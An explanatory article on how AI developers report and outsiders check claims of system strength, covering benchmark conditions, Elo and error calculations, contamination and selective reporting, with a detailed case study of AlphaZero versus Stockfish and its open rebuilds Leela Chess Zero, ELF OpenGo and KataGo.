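# How AI developers report the strength of their systems, and why some announcements are hard to verify

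## What a claim about an AI system's strength contains

AI developers regularly announce how strong their systems are. An announcement may concern a match against a named opponent, a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), or a discovery such as a mathematical proof. For example, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten the chess engine Stockfish, and OpenAI announced what share of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, its model o3 could solve. A *strength claim* is a developer's statement that a named system achieves a stated result on a stated test or against a stated opponent. Outsiders often have trouble checking such claims because the developer withholds the games, the code or the weights (the learned numbers that, together with the code, make up a trained model).

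A strength claim can be true or false only if it specifies the version of the system, the test or opponent, and the test conditions. The conditions are everything besides the system that affects the result, such as hardware, time, software tools and the wording of the prompts. They also include the number of attempts and the scoring rule, which deserve separate mention because they can change a result so much.

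Suppose a developer announces that a model named Heron scores 60% on a benchmark of 400 mathematics questions. (Heron and its numbers are invented.) The figure is for the version on sale, which answered each question once, without tools. A program scored the answers and accepted only those written exactly as in the answer key. Here is how the score changes when the developer changes one of these conditions and keeps the rest the same.

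| Fact changed | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 of 400 | 60% |
| Version: a larger model, not yet on sale, takes the test | 264 of 400 | 66% |
| Test: the developer drops the 100 questions rated hardest, of which Heron had solved 15 | 225 of 300 | 75% |
| Conditions: Heron may write and run code | 272 of 400 | 68% |
| Attempts: four tries per question, one success is enough | 287 of 400 | 72% |
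| Attempts: four tries per question, all must succeed | 203 of 400 | 51% |
| Scorer: a person also accepts 12 correct answers in an unusual format | 252 of 400 | 63% |

The two rows on attempts assume that Heron always solves 200 of the questions, never solves another 100, and has a 40% chance on each try at each of the remaining 100. One try yields 200 + 40 = 240 correct answers on average. With four tries, the chance of at least one success on an uncertain question is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. The chance of succeeding on all four is 0.4⁴, or under 3%. Evaluators use pass@k for the score that counts a question as solved if any of k tries succeeds, and a reader who overlooks the "@4" will overestimate Heron's single-try score by 12 percentage points.

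A model's benchmark score depends partly on how the test is run. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, looked at SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, in its newsletter *Why benchmarking is hard*. Switching only the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The set of problems can also vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems for two of its models because of trouble with the testing infrastructure.

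Government evaluators have begun to specify what information should accompany a score. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, the prompts, the settings and the scoring configuration. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

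### Match results and the Elo scale

Developers usually convert match results into Elo points. An Elo rating is a number on a scale where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of points each will score, with a win worth one point and a draw worth half. If a player scores a share *s* of the points, the rating difference *d* is, in the form that Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics* gives,

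d = 400 log₁₀( s / (1 − s) )

An even score gives a rating difference of 0. A 64% score corresponds to a difference of 100 points, and a 76% score to 200. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or a score of about 91%. As the score *s* approaches 1, the difference grows without limit, so winning every game gives no finite rating difference.

An Elo difference is relative to the opponent, and it doesn't show how many games were won, drawn or lost. A score of 75% over 100 games could be 75 wins and 25 losses, or 50 wins, 50 draws and no losses. In *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, Berg examined nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900, higher than any human has reached. Equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with more draws at higher ratings. Playing white, and so moving first, was worth about 39 Elo points. Berg also found that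 human favourites do slightly worse than the Elo formula predicts, while engine favourites do better. A rating gap measured against one opponent is therefore only a rough guide to results against others.

A rating also depends on test-time compute, the computation a system uses to answer a question or choose a move, not counting its training. The Chess Programming Wiki reports an experiment in which Andreas Strangmüller had the engine Komodo 9.3 play itself with twice the thinking time on one side, for 3,000 games at each time setting. Doubling the time added 144 Elo points in the fastest games and 51 in the slowest. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing a similar pattern in language models, whose performance on cybersecurity tasks rose steadily each time the amount of text they could generate was multiplied.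 If a claim omits the compute budget, readers can't tell whether a rival lost because it was less skilled or because it had too little time.

### How much of a score is chance

Play the same match again and the score will come out a little different. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and the range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of a score is its 95% confidence interval. For a match of *N* games in which a player wins a share *w*, draws a share *h* and scores *s* overall,

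standard error = √( (w + h/4 − s²) / N )

In a hypothetical match of 100 games, a system wins 30, draws 60 and loses 10. Its score is 60%, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 70 points. The standard error is √(0.09/100), or 3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 66%, or from 29 to 114 Elo points. The winner is very probably the stronger player, but the size of its lead is uncertain. If the same 60% came from 60 wins and 40 losses, the standard error would be 4.9 percentage points and the interval would run from 3 to 144 Elo points. An outsider therefore needs the numbers of wins, draws and losses, as well as the final score, to calculate the interval. The standard error formula also assumes that the games are independent. Testers often play each opening twice with colours reversed, and the results within each pair are correlated, which can make the formula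 overstate the error.

Benchmarks work the same way, without the draws. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions, so that the score becomes an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. For *n* questions marked right or wrong,

standard error = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Heron's score of 60% on 400 questions has a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 65%. If a rival model scores 63% on the same test, the standard error of the gap between them is 3.4 points, which is larger than the gap. Comparing the two models question by question reduces the error, because both tend to fail on the same hard questions. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the error falls to 2.4 points. Even then, the rival's lead could be due to chance. Outsiders can make this more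 precise comparison only if both developers publish their results for each question.

The error can also be larger than the formula gives. Some benchmarks ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will miss several of them together. On one such reading test, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one. Many published rankings ignore all this. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 general-knowledge questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for all 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas had to use the weaker test because results for each question were not public, but the stronger test could only have reduced the number of non-significant gaps.

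### Errors that more questions do not remove

A standard error accounts only for chance. It does not account for selective reporting, which means choosing which results to publish based on what they show, and which can mislead even when every published number is accurate. If two models are equally good, each will beat the other on about ten of twenty benchmarks by luck, and a developer who publishes only the ten its model won will make that model look consistently better. *GardenBench* (2026), a paper that introduces a daily test of language models, describes the custom of publishing a model's strong benchmark results and withholding weaker ones. It is less clear how much this distorts the overall picture. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared estimates of model ability from nine benchmarks that leading developers publicize with estimates from ten that they do not. It found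 no statistically significant evidence of strategic reporting or of tuning to the test, though a comparison of nineteen benchmarks could miss a modest effect.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a system's training data. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish two degrees of it. In the milder case, the model has trained on the benchmark's practice examples, so the test partly measures familiarity with one type of question instead of reasoning. In the worse case, the training data included the test questions or near copies of them, and the model can answer from memory. Either way, the score rises without a matching gain in ability. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train on huge amounts of web text, and people post benchmark questions online.

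The usual remedy is a held-out set, which consists of test problems that the developer of the tested system has never seen. NIST's new evaluation program relies on blind test data of this sort, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders cannot inspect hidden questions for errors. Esposito and Zhang (2026) respond in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that benchmark makers should keep the questions secret, because publishing them makes the benchmark less useful over time, but should publish how they write, select and score the questions to make the benchmark more trustworthy. Testing a model that runs on the developer's own computers also gives the developer the secret questions, so the tester must trust the developer not to keep them.

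### Three ways to check a claim

An outsider can inspect the released record, re-run the developer's system, or rebuild the system from its published description.

Inspecting the record of a result requires the least access. For a match, the record is the list of moves, and for a language model, it is the transcript. Kirgis and colleagues recommend including everything the model received, each step and tool call it made, its final answer, and the grader's instructions and decision. These records expose problems that are not visible from the score alone. In the cases Kirgis and colleagues collected, models had found the answers to security puzzles in online blogs, and graders had marked refusals as failures. In their own study of a customer-service test, faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered the measured reliability of leading models by nearly 50%. Inspection cannot show, however, whether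 the record is complete. For example, a developer could play a thousand games and release only the ten best, all of them genuine. Proofs are a special case because a mathematician or a proof-checking program can verify a theorem from the text alone, regardless of who or what wrote it. But the text does not show how many failed attempts came before it or how much people helped.

Re-running means repeating the test on the developer's own system. The tester needs the weights, or access to a hosted version that the developer leaves unchanged, along with the questions, prompts, settings and scoring rule. A re-run shows whether the reported score can be reproduced, and it lets the tester change the conditions, for example by giving both players equal hardware, choosing another opponent or using new questions. Re-runs often support the reported score. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions,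 Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores agreed closely with its own runs. But if a model was trained on the test questions, repeating the same test will reproduce the inflated score. A re-run also doesn't show whether the training method the developer described made the system strong.

One way to check a claim about a system's strength is to rebuild the system from its published description and test the result. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) ranks this above work with the original code and data, because a rebuilder has to think through every step of the design and is more likely to notice a flaw. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) argues that releasing code is not enough, since the code may differ from the method in the paper.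 For a rebuild to be possible, the developer must publish the full method, including minor settings, and either the training data or a way to generate it.

Checks also fail most often at the rebuilding stage. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce 22 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2016. They at least partly reproduced 86% of the papers that shared code and data, compared with 33% of those that shared only data. The gap is wide, though the sample is small and the limit of 40 hours per paper was most restrictive when they had to write the code themselves.

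A failed rebuild is hard to interpret because the original claim may be wrong, the description may lack a detail, or the rebuilder may have had too little computing power or bad luck. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which sixteen identical training runs of one small image-recognition network produced accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%. A successful rebuild is good evidence that the method works, but little evidence that the original match was fair, because the new system never played in it. Few groups outside the big developers could pay to train the largest language models, even with complete instructions, so these models are seldom rebuilt.

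## AlphaZero against Stockfish, 2017 to 2018

AlphaZero is a game-playing program made by DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a preprint not yet reviewed by a journal, reported that AlphaZero had taught itself chess from the rules alone and had then beaten Stockfish without losing a game. Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) and that many grandmasters used to prepare for their games.

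The 2017 version of Stockfish rated each position with a formula that programmers had written and tuned, and it searched about 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero used a neural network that gave a probability for each legal move and an estimate of how the game would end. A tree search used those numbers to choose which continuations to examine, so AlphaZero could manage with about 80,000 positions a second. DeepMind trained the network on 44 million games that AlphaZero played against itself. Training moved the network's estimates towards the actual results, and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search had ranked highest.

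### The hundred-game match

AlphaZero won 28 games of the 100-game match and drew the other 72. It won 25 of its 50 games with white and 3 of its 50 with black. All games began from the normal starting position. Each program had one minute per move and could not search during its opponent's turn. Stockfish 8 ran on 64 threads (parallel streams of search) with 1 GB of hash memory, and AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

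If the two programs had been equally strong, each would have had an even chance of winning any game that wasn't drawn, and AlphaZero would have won all 28 of those games about once in 270 million matches. The totals therefore leave little doubt that AlphaZero was stronger under these conditions, provided that DeepMind reported them correctly and the games were reasonably independent. Outsiders could not check either of these assumptions. Mike Klein's *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the first news report on Chess.com, called the match "closed-door", and DeepMind published only ten of the games.

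AlphaZero won all ten. It had won 28 of the 100 games in the match, so the chance that ten games picked at random would all be AlphaZero wins is about 1 in 1.3 million (28/100 × 27/99 × ... × 19/91). DeepMind plainly chose games that AlphaZero won, which is reasonable for a set of examples. The ten games show how AlphaZero plays when it wins, but they can't be used to measure its strength. A reader who had only these games would calculate a score of 100%, and hence an infinite Elo lead, when the reported score was 64%.

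The ten games give a hint that the games in the match were not fully independent. Three of them reach the same position after White's eleventh move, and two of those three stay identical until Black's sixteenth. In six of the eight games that AlphaZero won with white, Stockfish set up its queenside in much the same way. Because the ten games are a selection of wins, they may well be more repetitive than the full match. But if Stockfish repeatedly played the same bad lines, the 100 games contained less information than 100 independent trials would.

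Critics and defenders of the match argued over this point on TalkChess, a computer-chess forum, where DeepMind team member Matthew Lai answered questions as matthewlai (2018), in *Alphazero news*. Kai Laskos, one of the critics, gave the extreme example of two programs that always play the same move in the same position. If one of them wins with white and draws with black, it scores 1.5 points out of 2. It would also score 1,500 out of 2,000, but the other 1,998 games would add no information. Real engines are less repetitive because small timing differences between threads can change a move, but Lai accepted that games from the starting position had not varied much.

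Besides the ten games and one match score, the preprint included a table of results from 1,200 other games, 100 from each of the twelve openings that human players use most. AlphaZero won 290 of these games, drew 886 and lost 24, a score of 61% and a lead of about 78 Elo points. The table disclosed AlphaZero's losses, which readers who saw only the ten printed games might have thought DeepMind was concealing.

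AlphaZero's lead depended heavily on the starting position. In 100 games from the French Defence, it won 43 and lost none, a lead of about 160 Elo points. In 100 games from one line of the Sicilian Defence, it won 20 and lost 9, a lead of only 38 points, and it lost more games than it won when playing black. Luck is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The preprint did not give the moves or the thinking time for these games.

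### What the critics objected to

The best-informed criticism came from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. The chess journalist Peter Doggers printed Romstad's statement in full in *AlphaZero Chess*. Romstad had no doubt that AlphaZero played superhuman chess, but he thought the result was "not particularly meaningful" because of how DeepMind had set up Stockfish and the time control.

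One complaint was that Stockfish's 1 GB hash table was too small. A chess engine often reaches the same position through different orders of moves, so Stockfish stores its results in this block of memory to avoid repeating the work. At 70 million positions a second, a one-minute search covers 4.2 billion positions, so 1 GB allows about a quarter of a byte for each. Stockfish doesn't need to store all of them, but a table this small fills up quickly, and the engine then has to overwrite results that it will need again. Running many threads makes the shortage worse because they all share one table.

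Romstad also objected to the number of threads, which was far higher than anyone had properly tested. Threads that search the same tree partly duplicate one another's work, and programmers need many test games to find out how well an engine divides the search among them.

The fixed minute per move took away another of Stockfish's strengths. In an ordinary tournament game, an engine decides how to divide its total time among its moves. Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of effort into making it recognise critical moments and think longer there, which it could not do under the fixed limit. The limit put AlphaZero at much less of a disadvantage because its own time management was crude. Even in the later match, where it was free to choose, it used one-twentieth of its remaining time on each move, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero*.

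The version of Stockfish was also about a year old. Its developers improve it continuously, so a newer version would have been stronger. It is less clear how much this would have helped against AlphaZero. Lai argued that a new version gains more against older versions of the same program, or similar programs, than against a different kind of opponent.

Another issue was the opening book, a stored collection of good moves for the start of the game. The preprint describes a book as a standard part of a program like Stockfish but does not mention one among the match settings. AlphaZero had no book either, but it had played the opening tens of millions of times in training, so its network had in effect learned one, while Stockfish had to work out its opening moves during the game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, thought the match would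 have been closer with books. A varied book would also have reduced the repetition.

The objection to the hardware is the hardest to settle. Nakamura told Chess.com that AlphaZero was using "the Google super computer" while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop, and Romstad called the comparison "apples to orangutans". Nakamura exaggerated on both sides. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the training games but only four to play the match, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads, more than a 2017 laptop supported. Still, there was no obvious way to make the hardware equal. Stockfish cannot use a TPU, and AlphaZero's network needs a chip of that kind to run at a useful speed. Matching the machines by price could give a different result from matching them by power consumption.

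Romstad made a related complaint about the claim that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of training. Four hours on 5,000 TPUs is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. The four-hour comparison was also based on games played at one second per move. The network that played the 100-game match had trained for nine hours.

These objections mostly imply that Stockfish was weaker than it should have been, but none of them includes an estimate of how much weaker. Romstad predicted that a much larger share of the games would end in draws under more normal conditions, which a later match could test.

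### The thousand-game match

DeepMind played the later match in early 2018 and published the results that December in *Science*. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported 155 wins for AlphaZero, 839 draws and 6 losses. Their accompanying blog post, *AlphaZero* (2018), called the earlier results "preliminary".

The new conditions dealt with most of the complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish managed its own clock. It ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the TCEC final. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018), published on Chess.com, adds that Stockfish had 32 GB of hash memory and could consult the Syzygy endgame tablebases, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. The main text of the *Science* paper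 leaves out both details.

| | Preprint, December 2017 | *Science*, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's processing | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash memory | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | None mentioned | Syzygy |
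| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |
| Games published | 10 | 110 |

The 44 CPU cores in AlphaZero's column matter less than they seem to. They came with the machine that held the TPUs, and matthewlai wrote that most of them were idle during play.

The main match still used Stockfish 8 without a book, so DeepMind addressed those two objections in additional matches. AlphaZero beat the development version of Stockfish from January 13, 2018, which was nearly Stockfish 9, by almost the same margin as it had beaten Stockfish 8. This is some evidence for Lai's view that progress between versions matters less against an unfamiliar opponent. AlphaZero also beat a version of Stockfish that used Cerebellum, a strong opening book. It won again from the twelve human openings, and from the openings TCEC had used in its 2016 final.

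In another series, AlphaZero had less thinking time than Stockfish. It still won with one-tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had one-thirtieth. These games are the best available answer to the objection about hardware, because giving a program a tenth of the time is much like running it on a machine a tenth as fast. The hardware explains the win only if AlphaZero's four TPUs gave it more than a tenfold advantage in speed. They might have, depending on what counts as equal hardware. The *Science* paper also reports that one of these TPUs runs a network about as fast as a Titan V, a graphics card that anyone could buy.

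### How large the lead was

The formulas from the previous section turn both results into Elo leads. In the first match AlphaZero scored 28 + 72/2 = 64 points out of 100, so

d = 400 log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) ≈ 100

standard error = √( (0.28 + 0.72/4 − 0.64²) / 100 ) ≈ 0.022

The 95% interval for the score runs from 59.6% to 68.4%, which gives a lead of between 68 and 134 Elo points.

In the second match AlphaZero scored 155 + 839/2 = 574.5 points out of 1,000, so

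d = 400 log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52

standard error = √( (0.155 + 0.839/4 − 0.5745²) / 1000 ) ≈ 0.006

The interval for the score is 56.3% to 58.6%, and the interval for the lead is 44 to 60 points. Both assume the games were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

AlphaZero still beat Stockfish under the better conditions, but its lead shrank by about half. The drop of 48 points has a margin of error of about 34 points, so it is unlikely to be chance alone. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, as Romstad had predicted. AlphaZero remained almost as dominant in decisive games as before, winning 155 of 161.

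The 48 points don't measure the effect of the bad settings in the first match alone. DeepMind changed the clock, the memory, the tablebases and the number of threads at the same time, and it also trained a new network for AlphaZero. The longer thinking time would probably have narrowed the gap even if the first setup had been fair, because strong engines draw more often when they think longer. In the Komodo experiment described earlier, extra time was also worth much less in slow games than in fast ones. Only DeepMind could have separated these causes by changing one condition at a time, because no one else had the program.

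Some press coverage got the comparison wrong. In *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, on the news site ChessBase, Albert Silver (2018) gave AlphaZero's performance in the second match as "+104 Elo" and described the result as roughly the same as before. (He is not David Silver, who led the DeepMind work.) A lead of 104 Elo would require about 645 points out of 1,000, but AlphaZero scored 574.5, which corresponds to half that lead. Albert Silver also wrote that Stockfish had 32 MB of hash memory in the first match, while the preprint states 1 GB, 32 times as much. A reader who relied on the article would have thought the original conditions far worse than they were and missed that the lead had halved.

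### What DeepMind released

DeepMind published 210 games with the *Science* paper. *AlphaZero really is that good* (Colin McGourty, 2018) divides them into 110 from the main match and 100 that began from TCEC openings. The British grandmaster Matthew Sadler picked ten favourites from each group. The 210 games are much more informative than the ten from 2017 because they include AlphaZero's draws and defeats. Stockfish won one of the games in 22 moves, from a TCEC opening in a sharp line of the French Defence.

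An independent calculation from the 100 released TCEC games is less favourable to AlphaZero than the headline result. Kai Laskos (2018), in *Alphazero news*, found 17 wins, 75 draws and 8 losses for AlphaZero, a lead of about 31 Elo points. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +66, so these games alone don't quite establish that AlphaZero was stronger, though the interval may be too wide if the programs played each opening with both colours. Laskos still trusted this result more than the 1,000-game match because the set openings guaranteed variety.

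Lai disagreed. TCEC picks many openings that favour one side, and if an opening is nearly winning for White, White wins whichever program is playing it, so the result gives little evidence of which program is better. In the extreme case, two programs of very different strength would both win every game with White and finish level. The *Science* paper makes a milder version of the same point, noting that unbalanced openings led to more losses for both programs. The two figures, 52 and 31, come from different tests, and both sides are partly right. Games from the starting position repeat themselves and may exaggerate AlphaZero's lead, while lopsided openings reduce it.

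To answer its critics, DeepMind added matches against a newer Stockfish, against Stockfish with an opening book, and with a handicap. It did not release the games from these matches, so readers have only bar charts and a statement that AlphaZero won.

The opening-book match shows why the moves would have been useful. A forum member who measured the bars estimated that AlphaZero, playing black, won about 18% of its games against Stockfish with the book, compared with 2 to 4% against Stockfish without it. Stockfish's own wins with white also rose, from about 1% to 9%. It is odd for a good book to make Stockfish lose more often. On the page headed by Laskos and matthewlai, Lai guessed that the book had removed most of the randomness from Stockfish's play, so that it kept entering a line that wasn't very good. AlphaZero had also been choosing at random among its best opening moves, to avoid playing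 the same game twice. If Lai is right, the result reflects a weakness in the book more than the relative strength of the two programs. A few dozen of the games would have settled the question. Lai did not remember how many games were played, only that there were more than enough for statistical significance, but a large number of games does not rule out repetition.

Lai said that a journal supplement has limited scope, so the team had included the data that supported the paper's main claims. Lai described decisions about releasing more as "above my pay grade".

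DeepMind also kept the engine and its weights private. It published the main training settings and pseudocode, which describes the algorithm in a form close to a program but can't be run as it is. Lai, speaking personally, said that AlphaZero was closely tied to Google's internal systems, that releasing it would take a lot of work, and that the scientific value lay in the algorithm. That is a fair argument about the method, but a rebuilt version of AlphaZero can't settle doubts about the original match.

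No outsider could therefore re-run either match. Sadler and Natasha Regan, who were outside the company and writing a book about AlphaZero, did see more than the public record and analysed thousands of its games. They could judge the quality of the play, which impressed Sadler, but DeepMind had chosen the opponent's settings and the time limits. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin, in *gm joel benjamins analysis of the match alphazero vs. stockfish*, described the second match as private and its parameters as "somewhat arbitrary". *Science* had the paper reviewed before publication, but reviewers check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data and do not normally replay a thousand games.

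Keeping the program private also meant that nobody else could test newer versions against each other, so the comparison went out of date. By the time the paper appeared, Stockfish 10 was available, and Kaufman thought it would probably beat AlphaZero under TCEC conditions. Lai declined to guess and said that DeepMind's current AlphaZero was no longer the one in the paper. He hoped that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers were building from DeepMind's papers, would soon let anyone run such tests. Its results later confirmed the method.

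## Rebuilding AlphaZero from its papers: Leela Chess Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero's code or weights, but its papers described the method in enough detail for others to try rebuilding the system. AlphaZero was a simplified version of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned Go from self-play earlier in 2017, and the people rebuilding it used the papers on both systems. Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, Facebook built the Go program ELF OpenGo, and the programmer David Wu built KataGo, which also plays Go. All three projects released their code and weights, so outsiders could test these programs in ways they could not test AlphaZero.

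### What the papers gave and what they left out

The papers gave AlphaZero's self-play loop in exact form. Call the network's move probabilities **p** and its estimate of the result *v*, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search of 800 simulated continuations turns **p** into better probabilities, **π**, in which a move ranks higher the more often the search visited it. Once the game has ended with the result *z*, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

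loss = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls *v* towards the actual result, the second pulls **p** towards **π**, and the third keeps the weights small. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network improves by learning to imitate the search, and the next search starts from a better network.

Silver and colleagues also specified the network's input for a chess position, which is 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. For each of the latest eight positions, 14 grids record the pieces and any repetition. The other seven grids record the side to move, castling rights and move counts. The preprint gave the batch size, the learning rates and the amount of random noise used to make the program try unfamiliar moves.

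The AlphaZero preprint referred readers to the AlphaGo Zero paper for settings it did not list, but that paper also had gaps. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes the gaps that Facebook's team had to fill. The team found no value for the constant that balances trying new moves against looking deeper into good ones, or for the "virtual loss", a temporary penalty that stops parallel threads from all exploring the same move. They had to use AlphaGo Zero's figure for how many recent games to keep for training.

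Such constants can matter a lot. Facebook's team chose a virtual loss of 1. When they tried 0.1, the program won only 22% of its games against the version set to 1, a deficit of about 220 Elo points. Someone rebuilding the system who guessed a few of these constants badly might have concluded that the method didn't work.

### How volunteers rebuilt the chess program

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, announced Leela Chess Zero on the TalkChess forum in January 2018, a month after DeepMind's AlphaZero preprint. The project adapted the code of Leela Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto's open-source rebuild of AlphaGo Zero. The new project's main problem was computing power, because its volunteers had only their own computers.

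*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) uses the project as a case study and describes how it worked. Volunteers downloaded a small program that fetched the latest network, played games against itself and sent the records to a central server. After several tens of thousands of games, the server trained a new network. If it performed better than the old one, the volunteers' machines switched to it and the cycle repeated. Some people without a suitable computer contributed through Colab, a Google service that offered free time on GPUs, the graphics chips that most AI researchers use. The weights were public throughout, and contributors found and discussed faults on an open forum.

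Like AlphaGo Zero, the volunteers' training loop required each new network to beat the current best one before replacing it. AlphaZero had dropped that test and continually updated a single network. Keeping the test may have slowed the volunteers down. When Tian and colleagues trained two small Go networks for 12 hours each, one in each style, the AlphaZero-style network won all 100 games between them. They attributed this to the time that the older design spends waiting.

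The AlphaGo Zero paper described the type and size of its network, and Facebook copied them, so Tanksley and Wunsch go too far when they write that DeepMind withheld the network's architecture as well as its code. But the first description was incomplete. When the *Science* paper gave more details of the architecture and training in December 2018, the volunteers adopted them, and Leela became stronger and learned more efficiently.

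In April 2018, Leela entered the lowest division of the TCEC engine championship, where it won one game, drew two and lost 25. Its only win came when its opponent crashed. By the fourteenth season, which ran from November 2018 to February 2019, it had climbed through three divisions and qualified from the top division for the 100-game final against Stockfish.

Leela lost to Stockfish 49.5–50.5, with 9 wins, 81 draws and 10 losses. The formulas used earlier for AlphaZero's matches give a standard error of 2.2 percentage points and a 95% interval from 33 Elo points behind Stockfish to 26 ahead, so the match doesn't show which program was stronger. Stockfish 10 had been released by then, two versions after the one AlphaZero beat. Tanksley and Wunsch instead cite Leela's win in the TCEC Cup that February, but this is weaker evidence that the two programs were equally strong, because Houdini had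 knocked Stockfish out before the final.

The final was public, so anyone can see how much its result depended on the test conditions. In game 65 Leela reached a winning position but couldn't find the winning line and drew. Under the previous season's rules, the organisers would have stopped the game and awarded it to Leela, because both programs' evaluations had passed the old threshold. That alone would have made the match 50–50. In the next game the position was levelling out when the internet connection to Leela's GPU servers failed. The organisers replayed the game from the start, and Stockfish won.

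Leela won the finals in May 2019 and early 2020. Later in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to it, and it has beaten Leela in every final between them since. Leela has also moved away from AlphaZero. It uses a different type of network, and its developers now train most of its networks on stored games from earlier runs. The results from 2018 to early 2020 are therefore the relevant evidence about DeepMind's method.

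### ELF OpenGo and the 20–0 record

Facebook had the hardware that the volunteers lacked. Its main training run for ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs to generate 20 million self-play games over about 16 days. Tian and colleagues estimate that the program passed the best humans after nine days. Facebook released those games and 1,500 intermediate versions of the network.

To measure ELF OpenGo's strength against people, its developers hired four professionals ranked from 3rd to 30th in the world. Each played five games, with extra pay for winning. The program ran on a single GPU and took up to 50 seconds a move, while the humans had no time limit. ELF OpenGo won all 20 games.

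For a perfect score the standard error formula gives zero, as if 20 games had removed all doubt. A better approach is to ask how low the true win rate could be without making the result very unlikely. If the program wins each game with probability *p*, and the games are independent, it wins all 20 with probability *p*²⁰. The usual 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the lower bound is the value of *p* for which

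p²⁰ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025^(1/20) ≈ 0.83

At 95% confidence, the 20–0 record implies a true win rate of at least about 83% against these players, or an Elo lead of at least about 280 points. (A one-sided 95% bound would be 86%.) A program that won 90% of such games would go 20–0 about one time in eight. These bounds assume that the games were independent, which is doubtful because each player faced the same program five times.

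The 20–0 record against professionals also belongs to a different version of the system, a prototype from April 2018. Tian and colleagues say that nobody can reproduce the prototype, because the team changed the code during training. They later trained a new network from scratch in the 16-day run. That network never played the professionals, but it came out about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype in games between the two. Facebook AI Research's web page *ELF OpenGo* describes the 2,000-GPU training run and the 20–0 record in consecutive sentences, so a reader would naturally take them to describe one model. A reader who is unsure can download both networks and play them against each other, which was not possible with AlphaZero.

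### KataGo and the cost of rebuilding

Most research groups can't run a rebuild that needs 2,000 GPUs. Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, reduced the number to about 27. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) estimates how much computation the main Go training runs used. The chess figure below follows from DeepMind's preprint.

| System | Chips | Training time | Total chip-years |
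|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 5 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | 41 |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | 74 |
| KataGo | About 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 |

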